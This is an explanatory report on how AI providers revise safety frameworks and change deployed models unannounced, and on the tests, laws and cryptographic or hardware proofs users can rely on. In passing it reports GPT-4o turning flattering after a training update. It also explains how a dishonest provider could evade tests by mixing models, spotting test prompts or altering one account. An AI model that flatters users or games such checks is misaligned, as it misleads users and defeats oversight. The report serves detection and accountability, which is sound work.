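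Zhu collected every available public version of twelve developers' frameworks and each developer's own account of each revision. Zhu then traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, recording whether each one stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, who had to act, or how binding it was.

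The test for each material change was whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, Zhu coded the change as announced. If the account mentioned the general area but not the direction or substance, the change was partially announced. Otherwise it was silent. Four of the pairs, all from xAI, came with no account at all, so Zhu left them out of the rates. The other eight contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. This gives two rates, depending on how partial announcements count:

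strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

The higher figure depends partly on how finely Zhu divided the text. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments brings it down to 49%.

A summary can obscure a change. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had referred to AI research speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rate from 2020 to 2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", with no number, and the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". Anthropic's largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, made 86 material changes, 27 of them silent even on the lenient count. Its announcement explained at length why Anthropic had loosened some commitments, but didn't mention dropping a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

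Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Where the developer published an account, Zhu found that 70% of these weakenings were silent on the strict count, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. The omissions may not be deliberate, since the people who write the announcements may be keener to describe what they've added. Either way, a customer who relies on announcements will tend to think the commitments are stronger than they are.

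Zhu was the only human who did any of the coding, which is a serious weakness. Claude models helped with the first pass and carried out the checks, and they disagreed fairly often about whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced". They agreed much more often on whether a change was material and on its direction. The exact figure of 64% is therefore uncertain, but the general finding that announcements leave out many changes seems well supported.

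Anthropic has published a marked-up copy, or redline, for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full and found that the redline showed all five material changes, while the accompanying prose omitted two. The clinic should ask for a redline of any change to its assistant, because the provider's summary could leave out the part that matters most to its patients.

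Two sets of rules already cover these revisions. Since January 2026, California has required large developers that materially modify a framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to keep a changelog of how and why the framework changed, and to give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days. Neither requires developers to list every changed commitment. On Zhu's strict count, the rate of silent changes was 60% in the three revisions before the California law took effect and 67% in the five after it. That is too few revisions to judge the law's effect, but the rates show no sign of improvement.

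### What consumer law adds

The EU has a law aimed directly at companies that change a digital service after someone has signed up for it. Article 19 of Directive 2019/770, which member states have applied since 2022, covers changes that go beyond what is needed to keep the service up to the standard the contract and the law require. A company may make such a change only if:

- the contract allows it and gives a valid reason;
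- the consumer pays nothing extra; and
- the company informs the consumer clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a lasting form, such as an email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later.

The consumer loses this right to leave if the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the required standard. This is the closest any general rule discussed here comes to a right to refuse an update, but the consumer has no veto because the company chooses whether to offer the old version.

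The "valid reason" requirement is also fairly easy to meet. Examples in the directive's preamble include adapting to new technology or to more users, and "other important operational reasons". A provider could probably fit most model updates under one of these. Security repairs may fall outside Article 19 entirely, because the company has to supply the updates that keep the service secure. This exemption would suit urgent repairs like the Friday-night one.

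The directive protects people acting outside their trade or profession, so the clinic isn't covered, although member states may extend similar protection to small businesses. Someone paying for a chatbot at home is covered. So is someone who provides personal data instead of money, if the company uses the data for more than supplying the service and meeting its legal duties. A chatbot fits the directive's broad definition of a digital service, but no court appears to have applied Article 19 to a change of AI model. Under the preamble, harm should be judged objectively, so a user who misses an old model's manner would have a hard case, while one whose chatbot could no longer read documents would have a much better one.

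Facchini understands the EU's AI Act to set no notice period for changes to the model underneath a high-risk system. The company that offers such a system has to monitor it for as long as it is in use, but the provider of the underlying model still decides when that model changes.

In February 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, warned AI companies about quietly changing their terms. The warning covered companies that start sharing customers' data, or training AI on it, and disclose this only through a retroactive edit to their terms or privacy policy. The FTC has brought cases over such edits, settling with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, in 2004 and with the genetic-testing company 1Health.io in 2023. It accused 1Health.io of letting more types of businesses receive customers' data, including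 data it already held, without telling the customers. The 2023 order requires the company to get customers' express consent before sharing their health data with third parties.

Both cases concern data. The FTC does not appear to have brought a similar action against a provider for swapping a model or adding a filter, though a provider that sold a "fixed" version and secretly changed it could plausibly face a deception claim.

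European law also gives the clinic its strongest rights over data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a provider that handles patients' questions on the clinic's behalf may use them only on the clinic's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. It can't decide on its own to train a model on them. It also needs the clinic's authorisation to bring in subcontractors. If that authorisation is general, the provider must tell the clinic about each new subcontractor in time for the clinic to object. This is a legal veto, and it covers organisations as well as individuals. To enforce it, the clinic depends on audits, regulators and the threat of fines.

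The table sorts these instruments by what they give the user when the provider wants to make a change.

| Instrument | Veto? | Notice? | Exit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec and Claude's constitution | No | Revised text, usually once the change is made | Only by changing product |
| Microsoft's draft code | No | None | None |
| Providers' documentation | No | Yes, mainly for retirements, and editable | None |
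| Standard contracts | No | Little, and no promise to announce model changes | Yes |
| California and EU rules on safety frameworks | No | Afterwards, and often incomplete | None |
| Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 | No | Yes, for consumers | Yes, within 30 days, if the harm is more than minor |
| FTC action on quiet changes | In effect, over new uses of data in some cases | Yes, for changes in data use | None |
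| GDPR, for data handled on the clinic's behalf | Yes, over use outside its instructions | Yes, of new subcontractors | Depends on the contract |

A provider can agree to more than this. An order form could name the model version, list the filters and settings that count as part of it, and require the provider to give 90 days' notice by email before any of them changes. The clinic would then have a promise worth enforcing, if it could tell when the provider had broken it.

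## How do providers change a system unseen, and can users detect it by testing?

The clinic can't see into the provider's data centre, so it has to infer from the system's replies whether anything has changed. Testing can catch many changes that a provider makes by accident or doesn't try to hide, but it works much less well when the provider wants to hide a change.

### Six ways to change a system

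The crudest way is to bill for one model and serve another. The best evidence of this concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, often in countries where the official versions aren't available. Of the 24 endpoints tested (an endpoint is one model as served by one company), 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

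A subtler change is to compress the weights by storing each number with fewer bits. The model then needs less memory and costs less to run, but keeps its name and nearly all its ability. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test before compression to 8 bits and 77.8% afterwards.

A provider can also edit the system prompt. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation. It promised stricter review and began publishing the prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) count three such incidents with Grok in 2025 and attribute them to rogue employees or bad updates. Publishing the prompt is useful, but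 users still can't check that the published text is the one in use.

In September 2025, OpenAI began rerouting some sensitive or emotional ChatGPT messages to a different model from the one the user had picked. It had announced the general plan early that month, but many users discovered the switching themselves during conversations with GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that the router worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

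Replika, a companion app, is an older example of a provider adding a filter. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, blocked erotic role-play, and users found out when their companions started refusing it. After weeks of protest, Luka let people who had joined before that February return to the earlier version. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) calls relationships with AI systems "layered" because the provider is a third party that shapes them, though many Replika users probably hadn't thought about the provider's role until Luka made this change.

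The last way is to reduce how much the model reasons before it answers, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2 Thinking in January 2026. A company that relays requests between users and the provider can do this too. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, built a test relay that lowered the reasoning effort on requests before passing them to the real providers. Every altered request got a normal response, with no error message and no sign of the effort used.

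### Complaints and proof

Users often complain that a model has become worse. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a blog's round-up of complaints on the forum Hacker News, reports that this complaint recurs and that nobody can prove it. Such impressions are weak evidence because replies vary by chance and people may notice more of a model's mistakes the longer they use it.

But they are sometimes right. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's replies for weeks. Chauvin and colleagues note that, at their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic received complaints early on but found them hard to distinguish from the usual ones. Nobody had decided to change the model. One cause was that some requests went to misconfigured servers, which the clinic's configuration record doesn't cover.

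Users were also right that GPT-4o became unusually flattering in April 2025. OpenAI blamed a training update that had given too much weight to users' short-term approval, and rolled it back within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the name stayed "GPT-4o" throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

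In both cases the proof came from the provider. Without such an admission, a user has to rely on measurements, and even a clear drop in scores doesn't reveal its cause. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat the resellers' poor medical results only as evidence of different behaviour. They call a claim deceptive only when the replies match a particular other model, and even then they say the match supports substitution but doesn't prove it.

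### What a pinned name fixes

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether a provider's own labels could answer such questions. OpenAI's older programming interface attaches a code called system_fingerprint to each reply. OpenAI has said that the code identifies the configuration behind the reply, and has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign of change.

Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes. They sent the same prompt from the same account each time, with temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, so any variation in the code had to come from OpenAI. They used six model names, four of them pinned to dated versions.

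None of the six model names returned a stable code. The dated version of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different codes in 11,600 replies. The most stable, a GPT-4o version from May 2024, returned 37, and its most common code appeared in only 18.8% of replies. If the clinic's software raised an alarm at every new code, the staff would soon turn the alarm off.

The study shows that a dated name doesn't refer to one fixed configuration, and that users can't tell from the most detailed label OpenAI supplies which differences matter. It doesn't show that the answers changed. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what alters the code, and a different server or a software patch might be enough. It seems unlikely that one dated version had 163 different sets of weights in two months. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

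Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim about a system "bound" if people who later use the same name can reliably reach the configuration it described. The clinic's two months of test results are unbound. They may still be true of the system in use today, but the clinic can't establish that from the name alone.

### Comparing the spread of answers

Since replies vary by chance, one unfamiliar reply proves nothing. A statistical test compares many replies with many from a reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the standard version:

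1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect around ten replies to each from the reference, which can be the published weights or the same service at an earlier date.
2. Collect as many replies from the service under test.
3. Count how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position, and calculate the distance below.
4. Shuffle the two piles of replies together many times, recalculating the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, flag the service.

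distance = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the service) − 2 × (average match between the two)

Suppose two reference replies match in 12 of 50 positions on average. If the service runs the same model, its replies should also match each other, and match the reference replies, in about 12 positions, so the distance is about 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If the service's replies match each other in 14 positions but match the reference replies in only 9, the distance is 12 + 14 − 18 = 8.

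The 95% cut-off sets the false-alarm rate at 5%. That is fine for a single test, but a clinic that tested every day would get about 18 false alarms a year. A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more real changes.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It did better when one model replaced another, detecting every swap except some between closely related Llama models, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

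They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance would explain less than one. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 was. A flag could mean compression, a watermark or a mistake in the settings, and the test can't distinguish between these. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

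### Mixing and honest variation

Cai and colleagues found that a dishonest provider can beat such tests by mixing, which means sending only some requests to the substitute model. When the provider sent 20% of requests to a compressed model, Gao and colleagues' test caught it about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the test did poorly even without mixing. Classifiers trained to spot compressed models from their text were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking the model its name didn't work better, because the answer reveals at most the model's family, and a hidden instruction can usually make it name a different one.

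Tests can also mistake an honest change for a swapped model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a new system prompt or sampling setting can shift the replies enough to cause this error. For someone checking only the weights, the result is a false alarm. But the clinic's configuration record also covers prompts and settings, so this may be a change the clinic wanted to know about.

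A newer test tries to deal with both mixing and honest variation. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the claimed model themselves and measure how surprising each reply is to it:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / (usual spread of the surprise)

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the claimed model gives it. The expected surprise is the average for text the model wrote itself. The method first finds the temperature that brings the z-scores closest to zero overall, because an honest change of settings tends to shift all the replies together, whereas a substitute model adds a few odd ones. It then counts the replies with z-scores above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest provider would produce under any of 16 to 19 plausible settings.

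Mei and colleagues, who work for the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tested the method on real services. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 ordinary honest endpoints. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of catching a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings. Gao and colleagues' test caught no substitutions in the settings where Mei's team compared the two, but Mei's team had itself adapted that test to the same honest variation.

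All three failures involved the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B. In the worst case, the method had at most a 7% chance of detecting the swap even when a quarter of the replies came from the old release. These failures matter because a provider that wanted to save money quietly might well choose a closely related model. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so the clinic couldn't use it on Claude or GPT.

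### Tests that need only the replies

If the clinic can't get the weights, it can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues do this with prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on these prompts it gives sometimes one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to make one word more likely, and the model then stops giving the other.

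They find these prompts by sending many short random ones, three times each, and keeping those that get more than one answer. They then record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and later send each prompt three more times. An unchanged model that is evenly split between two words will still give the same word three times in a row a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½), so they average over the five prompts. In live monitoring, they also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

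Of 53 endpoints monitored for 23 days in early 2026, eight changed. One change matched Together AI's public changelog, where the company had recorded redirecting requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model on 29 January. The other seven have no confirmed explanation. These were mostly cheap endpoints, so the rate may not hold for the large companies' main products. Checking every hour would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. The method doesn't work on every service, because some hide the model's reasoning and others have no usable prompts.

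If the assistant uses tools, the clinic could also compare which ones the model chooses. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that such a test distinguished the models in all 630 pairs it compared. Small edits to the prompt rarely change the choice of tool, so the test is less likely to mistake such an edit for a change of model. For the same reason, the clinic could miss an edit that changes only the wording of dosage advice.

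Reasoning effort needs a test of its own. Zhang, Zhang and Liu's method, called SWAP, sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort the user pays for and once at a low effort. If a reseller secretly treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets part of it on the paid answer each time. Against a cheat the bet is fair, so the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Spreading the stake evenly over all betting fractions f from 0 to 1 gives, after s wins and no losses,

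stake = ∫ (1 + f)^s df = (2^(s+1) − 1) / (s + 1)

This is 18.1 after six wins and 31.9 after seven, so seven straight wins are enough to certify the service.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu tried this on seven commercial resellers, and six failed for at least one model. Of 89 audits, 69 ended in a certificate. Of the 20 failures, nine looked like reduced effort and 11 like extra effort, which can raise the bill for customers who pay by the token. The gap between high and low effort also varied from week to week at the original provider, so a failure doesn't prove cheating.

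A pass shows only that the paid request got better treatment than the cheap one. A reseller that cut the effort from maximum to medium could still pass, and so could a provider that lowered several settings together, as OpenAI did in January. Seven of the 27 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, could be tested only at great expense or not at all.

| Test | What it compares | What the user needs | Changes it can miss |
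|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Spread of replies against a reference | Weights or earlier replies | A substitute mixed into a minority of replies |
| Mei and colleagues | Replies against the claimed model's probabilities | The claimed model's weights | A close relative of the model |
| Chauvin and colleagues | First words on undecided prompts, then and now | Replies only | Changes that spare the test prompts |
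| *AgentProv* | Choice of tools | A trusted reference | New wording with the same actions |
| Zhang, Zhang and Liu | High-effort against low-effort answers | Replies, and a setting for effort | Cuts that leave a gap between the two |

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose the provider alters a fraction q of the clinic's requests at random, and the clinic can recognise every altered reply it checks. Each check misses with probability 1 − q, so the chance that n checks catch at least one altered reply is

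1 − (1 − q)^n

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/q. The clinic gets 40 replies an hour, so if it checked all of them it would need this long:

| Share of requests altered | Checks for a 95% chance | Time at 40 replies an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 45 minutes |
| 1% | About 300 | 7.5 hours |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 75 hours |

This is the best case. If the clinic recognises only one altered reply in ten, it needs ten times as many checks. False alarms are a bigger problem. If 1% of ordinary replies also look suspicious, 300 checks have a 95% chance of producing at least one suspicious reply even when the provider has changed nothing. The clinic then has to count suspicious replies and test whether there are more than false alarms would explain, as Mei and colleagues do.

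Their results show how much this reduces detection. With 200 requests and a 10% substitution, about 20 replies come from the wrong model, and the formula gives an almost exactly 100% chance of catching at least one. But in their tests with short Qwen replies, the method raises an alarm only if more than seven of the 200 replies look odd, and many replies from the older release look normal. The method caught the 10% substitution 33% of the time when the older release came from an outside host.

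The clinic can find a change with far fewer questions if it knows what to look for. Say the provider secretly installs the high-dose filter, and 1% of the clinic's questions concern high doses. Random checks would take about 300 questions to find it, but a pharmacist who deliberately asks about a high dose would probably find it with one. A few questions on the subjects the clinic cares about most are therefore more useful than hundreds of general ones, at least for finding changes that someone has thought of.

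### When the provider recognises the test

The formula assumes that the provider alters test requests as often as any others, but a dishonest provider can treat them differently. Cai and colleagues describe one that keeps a list of known test prompts, or looks for requests that resemble them, and sends those to the genuine model and the rest to the cheap one. For the test prompts, q is then zero, so 1 − (1 − 0)^n is zero however many the clinic sends. A provider could also tune the new configuration until it gives the old answers to the test prompts the provider expects.

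Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using two sets of prompts. Anyone can repeat the public set, while the tester keeps the other secret and replaces it over time. If the answers to the secret prompts change but the answers to the public ones don't, the provider may have adapted to the public set. The tester also has to vary accounts, locations and timing so that the secret prompts look like normal traffic. If the clinic sent fifty identical questions at three in the morning, the provider would recognize them as a test.

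The clinic has an advantage because its work supplies plenty of natural questions. It could remove the names from old questions, reword them and send a few each day among the live ones. But a provider that logs requests can learn to recognise each secret prompt once the clinic has used it. Chauvin and colleagues' undecided prompts are short and random, so they would stand out among patients' questions.

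A provider can also change the system for one customer only. If it altered just the clinic's account, an outside auditor could run 3,000 checks from another account and find nothing. Even if the auditor could sample all of the provider's traffic, a 95% chance of catching an altered reply would take more than 900,000 checks. The clinic sends about 320 requests in an eight-hour day, so if the provider handles 100 million in that time, q is 0.00032%.

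So the clinic has to test the system from its own account and can't rely on other customers having noticed nothing. Comparing results with another clinic still helps. If both send the same questions on the same day and get clearly different patterns of answers, they can ask the provider why. The provider would find it harder to single out the clinic if it couldn't tell which customer was asking, but it normally needs to know that for billing.

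## Can a provider prove which system answered?

Outside testing is unsatisfactory for an honest provider too. If the assistant's replies look odd one week, the provider can tell the clinic that nothing has changed but can't prove it. A cooperative provider could attach evidence to each reply that it came from the configuration both sides signed. Cryptographers have built mathematical proofs for this, and chip makers sell hardware that reports which software it is running. Both methods require the provider to commit to a configuration first.

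### Committing in advance

The clinic's configuration record already consists of fingerprints. If the provider publishes the fingerprint of record 7 before serving any replies under it, the provider commits to that record and can't later produce a different system prompt and pretend that both sides had agreed to it.

If a system prompt is only a few predictable sentences, the clinic could work it out from a plain fingerprint by guessing candidates and checking whether any of them has the same fingerprint. To prevent this, the provider adds a long random number, called a salt, to the prompt before calculating the fingerprint. The provider can still reveal the prompt and the salt to an auditor later, and the auditor can repeat the calculation.

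A Merkle tree lets the provider reveal only a small part of the weights, which are a huge file. Software fingerprints each block of the file, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and continues until only one is left, which the provider publishes. To reveal a block, the provider sends it with the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, which means about 20 fingerprints for a file of a million blocks.

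Tools for publishing commitments already exist. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a project that signs a model's fingerprint and enters the signature in a public log. A clinic that downloads a model can compare the file with the log. But if the provider hosts the model, the clinic never sees the file, so the provider could publish the old version's fingerprint and run the new one.

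A signed receipt sent with each reply doesn't prove which system answered. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that such a receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A false receipt would be useful evidence if the cheating were discovered some other way, but it wouldn't reveal the cheating. The provider has to tie its commitment to the calculation behind each reply.

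### Checking one path through the network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, do this with random spot checks. A neural network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function φ:

a_j = φ( Σ w_ij × a_i )

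Here a_j is the neuron's own number (its activation), a_i are the activations it receives, and w_ij are the weights. The list of all the activations from one run is the trace. The check has four steps:

1. Before anyone uses the model, the provider publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. When a question arrives, the provider runs the model and sends the answer with a commitment to the trace.
3. The clinic's computer sends a random number. This selects one neuron in the last layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
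4. The provider reveals the weights and activations needed for each neuron on that path. The clinic's computer checks them against the two commitments and repeats each sum.

The provider must commit to the trace before it learns which path the clinic will check, so it can't adjust only that path. Checking isolated neurons would work less well, because related models differ mostly in their later layers and a randomly chosen neuron could easily be in an early one. A full path also ends at the input, which the provider can't alter if the clinic knows what it sent.

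The largest model in the experiments was Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights. Anchuri and colleagues compared its chat version with the base version on 25 texts and found that the average gap between their activations was 0.013 in the first of 32 blocks and 0.267 in the last. They also compared two small image classifiers, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. Using 3,522 pictures of dogs, they tested 176,100 random paths and found a measurable gap on every one, although both models were good at recognising dogs.

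For Llama-2-7B, the method took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace and 12.44 milliseconds to check the proof. An older system, zkLLM, proves every step of the calculation and took 388 seconds to make its proof on the same machine. The faster method's proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes, but that would rarely matter.

The speed requires a weaker guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call "other-model soundness". It applies when a provider runs a different model, gets substantially different output, and submits that model's real trace. A provider that just wanted to save money might do this with a cheaper model. But if it compressed the original model's weights instead, the output might change too little for the guarantee to apply.

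The guarantee also doesn't cover a provider that invents a trace. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge one for Llama-2-7B by starting from the desired output and adjusting the activations to fit. None of the roughly 3.5 million paths they checked came close to matching. This result is encouraging but doesn't rule out other attacks.

A cheating provider could also alter a single neuron. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, one random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through the altered one, so the clinic would need to check around 12,000 paths for a 95% chance of catching the change. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem.

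Secrecy is the other obstacle, because the method requires a public architecture and every check reveals some weights and activations. A provider with a secret model would be unlikely to agree to this, and if the system prompt were hidden, the clinic would not know the whole input. The method is better suited to an open model that someone else hosts.

If two companies host the same open model, the clinic can also send both the question and, if their answers differ, have them compare their traces. They check the midpoint first, then the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on until they reach a single step that the clinic can calculate for itself. A trace of a billion steps would take about 30 rounds. Anchuri and colleagues give a protocol of this kind, which works as long as at least one company is honest.

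### Proving a whole reply without revealing the model

Song's system, FlashProve-Next, is for providers that want to keep details of their systems secret. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show a checker that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The provider commits to the weights, their number format, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule, and publishes the commitment as a single code, the model ID. The model runs on its usual software, with small additions that record intermediate results. After each reply, a separate program commits to this record, selects parts of it at random, and proves that those parts follow from the committed configuration.

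The proof supports the claim that the provider holds a record of a calculation that produced this reply to this request from the committed configuration. It also supports the claim that, in this calculation, the share of faulty computation is below a threshold σ and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule is below a threshold ρ. Anyone with the request, the reply, the model ID and the proof can check this on an ordinary processor. Each request includes a fresh random number from the customer, so the provider can't reuse an old reply and its proof.

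Every proof checks the hidden prompts in full, so catching a swapped prompt doesn't depend on luck. The rest does. If at least a share σ of the computation is faulty, the chance that k random checks all miss it is at most

(1 − σ)^k

Song sets σ and ρ at 0.5 by default and makes 105 checks in each of three groups: processing the input, generating the reply, and choosing the tokens. The number is so high because the provider can try again. In the standard version, its own computer derives the random choices from the commitments and the reply, so changing a salt produces a new set of choices. Song allows for 2^64 attempts over the life of the service:

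2^64 × (1 − 0.5)^105 = 2^−41

That is about one chance in two trillion. Song's overall limit is twice this, which leaves room for other ways the proof could fail.

The thresholds matter more to the clinic than that tiny number. At a threshold of 0.5, a provider could skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money affect far more of the computation than that. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes essentially all of it faulty, and so did compressing the weights in Song's tests, once the count included the steps that depend on them.

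FlashProve-Next can protect the clinic from a cheap substitute model, but not from a provider that wants to change one number in one patient's reply. Changing a single token can turn 5 mg into 50 mg. If the provider alters one token in a 200-token reply, all 105 token checks miss it with probability 0.995^105, or about 59%. If a check does hit that token, the provider can change the salt and draw again. Lowering both thresholds to 0.1 requires 2,073 checks in all and about 6.6 times as much work, and would still allow up to 19 altered tokens.

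### What a proof costs

Song first made a full proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights. The reply had ten visible tokens and 116 tokens of hidden reasoning, and took 3.84 seconds to generate. Proving it took 3,878 seconds (about 65 minutes) and produced a 150-megabyte file that took 12 seconds to check.

A later version cut the total time to about 570 seconds and the file to 8 megabytes, but it used a more powerful graphics chip and 153 checks instead of 315. Proving still took about 103 times as long as answering. In this version, the random choices come from outside after the provider has committed to its record, so the provider can't keep redrawing them.

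Proofs take so much computing that a provider wouldn't prove every reply. Song suggests committing to all replies and proving a random 1%, which would still roughly double the computing bill. If the provider used the wrong model for every reply, the clinic would very probably catch it within a working day. Each proof arrives minutes after its reply, so the clinic would detect a wrong model only after sending its messages, unless it held them until the proof came.

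The largest model whose reply Song proved was Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, but that run used only six random checks. A test on a 30-billion-weight model covered one component, revealed the weights it used, and wasn't tied to the reply the customer received.

Other systems have handled larger models, but with compromises. Song describes an earlier system, FlashProve, that handled a model with 400 billion weights using about 72 times the computing needed to process a prompt normally. It proves an integer version of the model, whereas services normally calculate with rounded decimals, so the proof covers a close approximation of the model that answered. Another system proved 5 of the 163 blocks in Llama-2-70B in 1,259 seconds, without keeping the model secret.

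Rounding is a problem for FlashProve-Next too, because a strict check could reject honest work. Song found that a default setting in the software PyTorch rounded some results so coarsely that most of the affected calculations fell outside the check's tolerance. With that setting off, none of 392,928 honest blocks of computation failed. A provider would therefore have to turn this setting off on its servers before it could prove anything, and repeat the tests on each new type of chip.

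Song checked much of the mathematics in Lean, a proof-checking language, but not the link between that mathematics and the software. In a test, the software's checker accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 attempts to cheat, including altered weights, a changed system prompt and a changed reply.

The first version does not cover separate classifiers that block or summarise text. If one of these classifiers stops a request before the main model runs, an empty reply counts as valid. The provider's high-dose filter could work this way, and the clinic would get a valid proof of an empty reply. The provider could commit to the classifier as a separate model with its own proofs, but the clinic would have to know to ask for this.

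### Letting the chip report

Attestation replaces most of this mathematics with trust in hardware. It works as follows:

1. As the machine starts, the chip fingerprints the software it loads. These fingerprints are the measurements.
2. Software in the machine's sealed area creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip signs the measurements and the public key with a signing key of its own, which the chip's maker vouches for.
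3. The clinic's software checks the signature, then looks for the measurements in a transparency log. This is a public record to which the software's publisher adds the measurements of each release. Anyone can read it, and the publisher can't alter or remove an entry without leaving signs that others can detect.
4. If the measurements are in the log, the clinic's software encrypts the patient's question with the public key, so that only the machine it has just checked can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

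The last step prevents an override that would expose data, because the question never reaches unlisted software. The clinic's data veto requires this protection. A provider can also attest every machine with little overhead, but proving every reply is not feasible for now. Song cites measurements on an NVIDIA H100 chip in which throughput fell by 2.9% with 64 requests running at once and by 15.4% with only one.

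### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the service carries out the steps above. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed, and no one can load more code while the server is running. Apple left out the remote access tools administrators normally use, and allows only a fixed set of logs and performance figures to leave the server. Apple adds the measurements of every production release to a public log, and the user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements match one of those releases.

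The system also makes it hard to single out one user. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without showing who sent it. The software that distributes requests therefore can't steer a particular person to a compromised server. A similar arrangement could make it much harder for a provider to alter only the clinic's account, which outside testing can't protect against.

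Apple promises to publish the software for inspection within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out first. Devices may therefore trust a release before outsiders can inspect it. In principle, a harmful release could run for three months this way, during which a clinic with 320 requests each working day would send about 20,000. The log would still show which release was responsible.

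The greater weakness is that Apple fills so many of the roles. It designed the chips in the original servers, writes and approves the servers' software, and makes the devices that check the servers. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objects that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple has brought in some outsiders. One observes the checks on new servers, and SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* reports that Apple gave researchers a virtual laboratory for examining the software. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) says that Ernst & Young examined Apple's statement about its controls over preparing the servers. An auditor is most useful for checking things that a chip can't, such as whether staff followed the procedures.

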